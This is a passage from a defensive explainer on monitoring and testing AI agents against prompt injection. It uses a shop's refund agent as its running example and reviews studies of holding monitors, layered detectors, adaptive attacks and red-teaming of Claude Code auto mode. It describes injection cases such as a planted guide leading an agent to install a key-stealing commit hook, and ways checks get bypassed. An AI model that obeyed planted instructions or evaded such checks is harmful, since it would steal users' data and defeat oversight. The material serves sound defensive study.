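Sometimes a check has too little information to decide when a request arrives. *Kairos* lets a monitor hold an effect and decide later, instead of allowing or refusing it immediately. The agent runs in a virtual machine, and its file changes and network requests must cross a boundary that the monitor controls. A written policy releases an effect if the values that determine it, such as a recipient's address, come from trusted sources and the destination is allowed to receive the data. The policy refuses anything the operator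 has forbidden, and the monitor holds the remaining effects where it can.

Kairos holds each type of effect differently. It puts changed files in a copy of the folder that only the agent uses, so the real folder stays unchanged. If the agent sends a message and doesn't need the answer, Kairos stops the message at the boundary and gives the agent a stand-in reply. Kairos can't hold a web page request for later, because the agent needs the page, so it has to decide whether to allow the request before sending it.

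Later steps may build on something that hasn't happened yet, so Kairos holds their effects too and decides on the whole group together. It must do this before the task ends, or before anything based on a stand-in reply leaves the machine. A separate language model makes the decision based on the user's task, the held effects, where those effects' values came from, and the steps that led to them. The model can't overturn a refusal by the policy. If it fails or returns an unreadable answer, Kairos treats that as a refusal.

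For example, an online guide might tell a coding agent to install a small program that runs whenever the agent commits its work. Legitimate guides do this too, so refusing would often be wrong. Kairos holds the installation and the agent carries on. When the agent commits, the program tries to send out the user's private key. The policy blocks that, and there is now good reason for the deciding model to discard the program.

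The researchers tested Kairos on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with hostile instructions planted in the material. Attacks on a GPT-4.1 agent succeeded 47.0% of the time without a defence and 2.7% with Kairos. Without an attack, the agent completed 85.1% of tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without it. A strict version that refused every uncertain effect stopped about as many attacks, but the agent then completed only 42.7% of tasks.

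The strict version removed both the delay and the deciding model, so the comparison doesn't show how much the delay contributed. A model that decided immediately might have recovered much of the lost work. The benchmark also used simulated tool calls, so it didn't test the virtual machine's boundary.

Holding works less well on long tasks. In a benchmark of open-ended tasks, those that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their usual success rate, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%. In another test, an attacker rewrote the planted text over six rounds and succeeded 8.8% of the time. These successes came in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the deciding model treated the document's instructions as the user's own. "Please deal with ticket 4417" is a task of that kind.

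Refunds are fairly easy to hold because customers already expect to wait for their money. The shop could hold large refunds for an hour and run the check again before paying, in case a second claim on the same order or a report of a stolen account has arrived. It would also have to hold the email telling the customer the money is on its way. If a refund that was still undecided after an hour went out automatically, an attacker could bypass the check by waiting.

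### Different detectors for different actions

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes an agent system with four levels of checking: fixed rules, then a list of known dangerous patterns and a small text classifier, then a language model that evaluates the action, and finally a person. Fokou sent test actions straight to these checks, as if an attacker already controlled the agent, and compared two configurations.

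| Configuration | Attacks blocked | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier on every action type | 280 of 280 | 18 of 50 |
| Seven action types go to the language model instead | 277 of 280 | 0 of 50 |

The seven types include writing and deleting files, sending email and making web requests. All seven skip the text classifier but still go through the fixed rules and the pattern list.

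The text classifier caused 14 of the 18 wrong refusals, each time labelling legitimate input as an injection with a confidence of 1.00. Fokou had trained it to find prompt injections in text, and it was 98.8% accurate in its own test, but in the agent system it received file contents, emails and web requests. The language model caused the other four, which Fokou attributes to variation between runs because the commands involved took the same route in both configurations.

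The three attacks that got through in the second configuration deleted a temporary file, sent data to a plausible web address and listed the machine's environment variables, which can contain passwords. The language model judged all three harmless. It receives only the action and its contents, which makes it harder to manipulate, but it doesn't know what task the action is for. The attack that listed the environment variables appears to have been an ordinary shell command. Such commands take the same route in both configurations, so the new routing may have caused only two of the misses.

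These results count against using one detector for everything, because a detector can be accurate on the material it was trained on and poor on other material. All seven action types still went through several checks, so the results don't justify exempting any of them. The system chose the detector by the type of action, which the harness can identify with certainty, while a trust classifier relies on evidence that an attacker may be able to supply. In the shop, refunds can be checked against the refund policy, and emails can be scanned for links and other customers' details.

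The figures probably overstate the system's performance. It wrongly refused none of 50 legitimate actions, but the true rate of wrong refusals could still be about 6%. Fokou also added rules and 17 patterns after early tests revealed gaps, and doesn't mention using new attacks in the final test.

The language model is limited by default to 100 evaluations a day, so actions could bypass its check once the limit is reached. When the text classifier was running on everything, the language model made the decision on 73 of the 280 blocked attacks, although Fokou argues that the earlier levels alone keep the system safe. Once the limit is reached, the system should hold or refuse any action that still needs an evaluation.

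### Trust as one input to the policy

None of the methods so far treats one requester better than another. The strongest case for doing so is the access programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic run for verified professionals in cybersecurity and biology. The shop can check a refund request against an order, but no similar record shows whether a question about malware comes from a defender or a criminal.

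An example with invented numbers shows when verification should change the decision. Suppose members of the public send one attacker's request for every 1,000 honest ones, and verified professionals send one for every 100,000. If a request's wording is 50 times as common in attackers' requests as in honest ones, the odds that it comes from an attacker are 1 to 20 for a member of the public and 1 to 2,000 for a verified professional.

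Refusing makes sense if those odds are higher than the harm of a wrong refusal divided by the harm of a wrong approval. If a wrong approval is 100 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the threshold is 1 to 100, and the policy should refuse the public and help the professional. If a wrong approval is 10,000 times as bad, the threshold is 1 to 10,000, and the policy should refuse both. This is why verified users can reasonably get help with much of cybersecurity but shouldn't get help with a biological weapon.

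A programme like this should relax a specific refusal and leave the rest of the check running. A security professional's status could allow detailed help with finding a weakness, while the policy still requires the consent of the system's owner. A biologist's status could allow more detail about ordinary laboratory methods. The system should still log both people's requests and screen them for the most dangerous material.

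Some prohibitions should apply no matter who asks. Anthropic added "hard denies" to auto mode for actions such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. The classifier is designed never to approve these actions, even at the user's request, and an organisation can add its own hard denies. The user can still leave auto mode or run the command by hand, so the prohibition limits the agent more than the user.

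Verification can fail when someone steals or borrows a professional's account, when a real professional attacks a system without permission, or when an honest professional's agent reads a document with planted instructions. Verifying identity gives no protection against planted instructions, as the example of the shop's staff lane showed. In the example with the dividing line at 1 to 100, the special treatment stops being justified once verified accounts produce more than one attacker's request for every 5,000 honest ones, and a few stolen accounts could be enough to exceed that rate.

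The company therefore has to be able to withdraw verification quickly. The check should look up a person's status for each request, not only at login. Withdrawal should also cancel stored approvals and send any effects still on hold back to the check. A security tester's access could cover only the systems named in the contract for each test and expire when that contract ends.

A reviewer should read a programme's current terms to see what it relaxes, what it still refuses, what it records and how it ends access. If the check can no longer refuse anything a verified person asks for, the programme has become a bypass path.

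### Choosing the depth of a check

The table applies these methods to the shop and the other agents discussed so far. Where trust can reduce the depth of checking, it changes one condition, and the request still goes through the check.

| Request | Possible harm | Can someone undo it? | Depth of check | May trust lower it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a customer's record | Someone gets another person's details | No, once they leave the shop | Rules that limit the lookup to the customer on the ticket | Yes, staff may look up other customers for their work |
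| Refund of $80 or less | Small loss, unless repeated | Rarely | Refund policy, limit on the total, random review | No |
| Refund over $80 | Larger loss | Only while the shop holds it | Refund policy, then the reviewer | No, staff have a higher limit but the same review |
| Email to a customer | Leaked details or a harmful link | Only before sending | Check of recipient and text, with a hold if it depends on a held refund | No |
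| Edit to committed source code | Broken program | Yes | Rules on which files the agent may change, then review before release | Yes, a trusted developer's change may need fewer reviewers |
| Edit to a file that another program acts on | Lost servers or data | Often not | Classifier, with the change held until it decides | No |
| Script from an outside source | Lost or stolen files | Only inside a sandbox | Sandbox, then a check of the effects | No, though an unchanged script may reuse an approval within one task |
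| Help with a security test | Break-in at another organisation | No | Cascade, plus proof of the owner's consent | Yes, for a verified tester and the named systems |
| Help with a biological weapon | Mass deaths | No | Full cascade, then refusal | No |

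## Testing the design and keeping it sound

The shop now has one refund policy in front of the payment company and a rule for how closely to examine every other kind of request. Its engineers still need to test whether the running system matches the design. Gemini CLI partly ignored its operators' allowlist, and Son's first count of checked paths was far too high. The tests below have a fair chance of catching mistakes like these. They should run in a copy of the system, with a practice account at the payment company.

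### Four tests for a missing check

The tester begins with a refund that nobody is allowed to make, such as $400 to a card that didn't pay for the order, and sends it by every route in the inventory. The check should refuse it each time and log the same reason. If the nightly retry job reports a timeout instead of "wrong card", the request may never have reached the check. The tester also sends one valid refund by each route, because a broken route blocks every request and would otherwise look secure.

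Next, the tester tries to make untrusted requests look trusted by supplying each trust signal without being entitled to it. For example, he might put what looks like a staff instruction in a ticket. The share of attempts that succeed is an estimate of b for people who are trying, which is the value to use in the break-even formula. The shop has closed its staff lane, but staff still have a higher refund limit, which a customer who could pass for staff would also get.

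The third test compares actions with decisions. The payment company has a list of refunds, and the check has a log of approvals. Any refund without an approval bypassed the check. The shop should match the two lists entry by entry, because the totals would still be equal if five unapproved refunds went through and five approved ones failed. In the stress test by Ji and colleagues, this comparison would have revealed the 93 file edits that skipped the classifier. The comparison doesn't require an attack, so the shop can also run it every night on the live system.

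A test of the design needs a record that the agent doesn't write. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which, for most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply gave no sign of it. Participants carried out 8,648 successful attacks, so a tester who reads only the agent's replies will miss some attacks.

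Finally, the tester switches the check off and sends legitimate refund requests by every route. No refund should go through. The tester then repeats this with the check running slowly, returning nonsense or restarting halfway through a request. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes several such failures a tester could reproduce. A company's network gateway may cut off a response before the verdict arrives, or rewrite the verdict so that Claude Code can't read it, and Claude Code then denies the action. Claude Code can also deny an action if a user's script changes the input after the review.

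### Why a fixed set of attacks misleads

A check that runs on every request can still make bad decisions, particularly if it is a model or a text filter. Developers often test it against a fixed set of attacks written before the check existed, but a real attacker can see what fails and try something else.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, with attacks adapted to each one. In their original reported results, most of the defences stopped almost all attacks, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) then automated a cheaper method, in which a language model rewrites an injection over six rounds and is told only how often each version worked. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, and the *AutoDojo*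 figures are for an agent running GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Tested by | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that mark or repeat the trusted text | Nasr and colleagues | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections | Nasr and colleagues | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard, a text filter | Ma and colleagues | 0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter, which removes injections from text | Ma and colleagues | 12.6% | 33.4% |
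| DRIFT, which restricts the agent's actions | Ma and colleagues | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Nasr and colleagues' attack had a 71% success rate against PIGuard, probably in part because it also received the filter's confidence score. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports the same kind of gap on a small open model, where attack success rates were low for fixed attacks but reached up to 50% for adaptive ones against the same defences.

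Nasr and colleagues blame overfitting, because developers often build a defence using known attacks and it learns to recognise those. They also found that automated attacks alone aren't enough to test a defence. Their automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected subset of cases, while the people in their competition collectively succeeded in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken at all, so their 90% figure doesn't predict what will happen to a small shop. All 12 defences depend on a model recognising or resisting hostile text, and none compares a payment with an order. The refund policy doesn't depend on the wording of a ticket, so rewording a ticket can't change the policy's rules. The tester should instead vary the amounts, accounts and timing, and report how much money he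 could extract.

Ma and colleagues found that defences that restrict what an agent may do generally held up better than filters, though some of them also stopped the agent from completing legitimate tasks. The results also depended on the type of task. PIGuard let through 17.3% of adaptive attacks when the user had specified the whole task, but 54.2% when the user had left the choice of action to a document. "Please deal with ticket 4417" is the second type of task, so a test made up of precise requests would make the shop's agent look safer than it is.

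Their results also show why a test needs a run with the defence switched off. Only 0.3% of the fixed attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so even a useless filter would have scored well with that model.

### Stronger models and stronger attackers

Newer models resist injections better, so a small test may find no successful attacks even when the system is still vulnerable. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. They broke all 13, but only 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. At 0.5%, someone who made 140 independent attempts would still have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Successes continued at a steady rate throughout the competition, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

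A low success rate per attempt can therefore be misleading. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports that an automated attack succeeded against GPT-5 about 5% of the time, but 30% of the time when allowed four attempts. Four attempts at 5% each can't succeed more than 20% of the time, so the two figures must count success differently, but repeated attempts clearly helped.

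The attacker's ability also matters, because testing only with weaker attackers can miss attacks that a stronger one would find. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report from November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues had teams of agents attack several models in 100 scenarios. In the main comparison, three weaker models found no successful attack on Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts per scenario. When Argon attacked itself, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 with up to 320.

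The researchers had switched off Gemini's usual defences, and the attacks asked only for an irrelevant tool call, which a model may be more likely to carry out than theft. Attacks on a deployed product could therefore succeed much less often. But a clean test result can go out of date when a stronger attacking model comes out, even if the tested system hasn't changed.

An attack can also fail because the attacking tool doesn't work. Hofer and colleagues found that some attacking models refuse to write injections. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method against injections, tried an automated attack that never received enough feedback to improve. The paper rightly doesn't count that attack's failures as evidence of robustness. Before trusting a result of zero successful attacks, a tester should confirm that the same tool can break an undefended system.

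### What zero successes in 720 runs means

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test it. The firm ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

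p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

Choosing n is difficult because a model that ignores a planted instruction once will probably ignore it again. Ten runs of one scenario therefore provide less information than single runs of ten different scenarios. If ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, the 720 runs are equivalent to about 720 / (1 + 9ρ) independent runs.

| Correlation between runs of a scenario | Equivalent independent runs | Upper 95% bound |
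|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

Trajectory Labs' published results don't include the correlation, so 4% is the safer figure to quote. It applies only to attacks drawn from the same source as the 72 scenarios, and the test gives no bound for other kinds of attack.

That restriction matters because the attacks weren't adaptive in the sense used above. Their developers had tuned them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't in the test. Hofer and colleagues found that attacks tuned on small open models didn't carry over to GPT-5, so attacks tuned on the tested models might well have succeeded more often. Willison (2026) writes in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that in August 2026 the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a chain of individually harmless steps that succeeded in most of a handful of runs.

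The test is also little evidence of what auto mode adds, because the models resisted nearly every attack without it. With permission checks bypassed, the same attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, which would be two successes if each of the three models faced all 720 attempts. The comparison is more informative for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer.

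Anthropic doesn't claim that the classifier is as reliable as a score of zero might suggest. Its documentation warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations, and its announcement recommends that users still review high-stakes production changes themselves. Where users need a guarantee, Anthropic recommends deny rules. These apply before the classifier, and neither the classifier nor the user's stated wishes can override them. However, the rules match the text of a command, and the documentation acknowledges that in Code Mode, Claude can write a command in a form that a rule doesn't match, so a sandbox or withholding a required password is a firmer barrier.

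The same formula applies when the shop tests whether outsiders can earn trusted status. If 20 independent attempts all fail, b could still be as high as 14%. The shop would need about 56 failures in a row to bring that upper limit below its hypothetical break-even point of 5.3%.

### Nine misses in 52

The range of 9% to 30% given earlier for Anthropic's 17% miss rate on overeager actions is a Wilson interval, a standard way to work out the uncertainty in a rate:

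(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p = 9/52, n = 52, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. A team that expects 100 such actions a year should plan for between 9 and 30 misses, even if its work closely resembles Anthropic's. Four times as many cases with the same miss rate would narrow the interval to between 13% and 23%. The 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out had a miss rate of 5.7%, with an interval of only 4.4% to 7.3%.

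It is also hard to tell from a small set whether a new version is better. Suppose a revised check misses five of the 52 cases instead of nine. The two intervals overlap heavily, so it helps to compare the results case by case. Say the new version catches five cases that the old one missed and misses one that the old one caught. If the two versions were equally good, a split of these six changed results at least that favourable to the new version would happen by chance about 11% of the time. That is mild evidence of an improvement, and the newly missed case is worth examining separately.

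### Find, fix and retest

Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested auto mode with a better procedure in a two-week pilot. Its researchers inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, with recommendations. Anthropic then changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo retested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic never received.

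According to Anthropic, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and held-out attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

This result deserves to be taken seriously because the test included a held-out set, and a developer can always patch the examples it has been given. But the 7% miss rate also covers attacks that Anthropic had been given. If the old version also missed 12% of the held-out attacks, the reported changes would leave a miss rate of about 7.8% there (the 6% still missed, plus 2% of the 88% that the old version caught). Anthropic doesn't report a separate miss rate for the held-out set, the number of attacks, or the effect on false alarms. It warns that the attacks were deliberately hard, so 7% isn't the miss rate on ordinary work.

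Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists design questions that came up in the pilot, though it gives no results of its own. One is whether a check should block a risky change when the agent makes it or when the change takes effect. Another is what counts as the user's permission in a task that runs for days. Apollo has a commercial interest in this kind of testing because it is developing a monitoring product and invites other companies to commission similar tests.

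The shop can copy the procedure without hiring anyone. One person collects attacks, gives a random half to the engineers who maintain the policy, and keeps the other half private. After a fix, she runs both halves along with a set of legitimate requests. If she shows the engineers an attack from the private half, she moves it to their half and has to write a replacement.

### Keeping exemptions from spreading

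A design that passes these tests can fail them months later, because people add exceptions to get their work done. Anthropic found that the share of active command-line users with their own rules allowing shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Only 5% of users had allowed every shell command, but another 43% had allowed a whole interpreter.

Allowlist entries aren't the only exemptions that need an owner, a reason and an expiry date. The shop's register has this entry for small refunds:

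| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exemption | Refunds of $80 or less skip the reviewer |
| Owner | Head of customer support |
| Reason | The reviewer can spend longer on larger refunds |
| Limits | The refund policy still applies, with a cap on each customer's total and a random review of 5% |
| Expiry | 31 March, unless the owner renews it |
| Ends early if | Random reviews find that more than 1% of these refunds are fraudulent |

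If nobody renews the exemption, small refunds go to the reviewer from 1 April. Having to renew it makes the owner look at what it has cost.

The shop should also track the share of traffic that uses each exemption. An alert that compares this week with last week will catch a sudden attack but may miss steady growth, so a second alert can compare the current share with that on the day the owner approved the exemption. The requests can change while the totals stay the same, so the shop should also look for a cluster of refunds at $79.

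Unused allow rules are the easiest to remove in a review. The others need another look whenever a tool changes, since an old rule can cover a new ability. Auto mode used to apply users' allow rules for Monitor, a Claude Code tool that runs commands through the shell, so a rule that allowed the whole tool let those commands skip the classifier. Anthropic fixed this in a later version by making auto mode ignore such rules, as it already did for other broad rules.

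The model behind a check can change without anyone editing the policy. If the usual classifier model is unavailable, Claude Code uses a fallback, which may have different error rates, so the log should record which model produced each verdict. Apollo Research expects to repeat its tests when a new version of a monitor comes out or when the models it watches become riskier. A similar schedule would suit the shop.

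| Event | What to run again |
|---|---|
| A new tool, or a new option on an old one | All four tests for a missing check, and a review of the rules that match the tool |
| A new model in the agent or the check | Adaptive attacks and honest requests |
| A change to the refund policy | Forbidden and honest refunds by every route |
| A much stronger model that attackers could use | Adaptive attacks, even if the shop has changed nothing |
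| Three months without any of these | The test with the check switched off |

False alarms need as much attention as misses, because they give people a reason to avoid the check. Signs of avoidance include staff sharing a manager's login, splitting one refund into several small ones, or resending a request in different words. In a coding tool, they include more sessions with permissions bypassed and a larger number of broad allow rules. Anthropic reports that engineers at the payroll company Gusto were drifting towards bypassing checks because of constant prompts, and that Gusto adopted auto mode to stop this.

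About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May have included a refusal by the classifier. That figure doesn't measure how many of the refusals were right, though Anthropic presents it as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate work. To find out how many were right, someone has to read and judge a random sample of refusals each week.

The sample should cover each kind of work separately, because an average can hide the kind where people are losing patience with the check. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the stress test by Ji and colleagues, false alarms rose from 9.2% on low-risk tasks to 34.8% on high-risk ones, so people doing the riskiest work had the most reason to turn the check off. If the shop finds a similar pattern in its large refunds, it should fix the rule causing the false alarms and keep checking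 everyone's requests.
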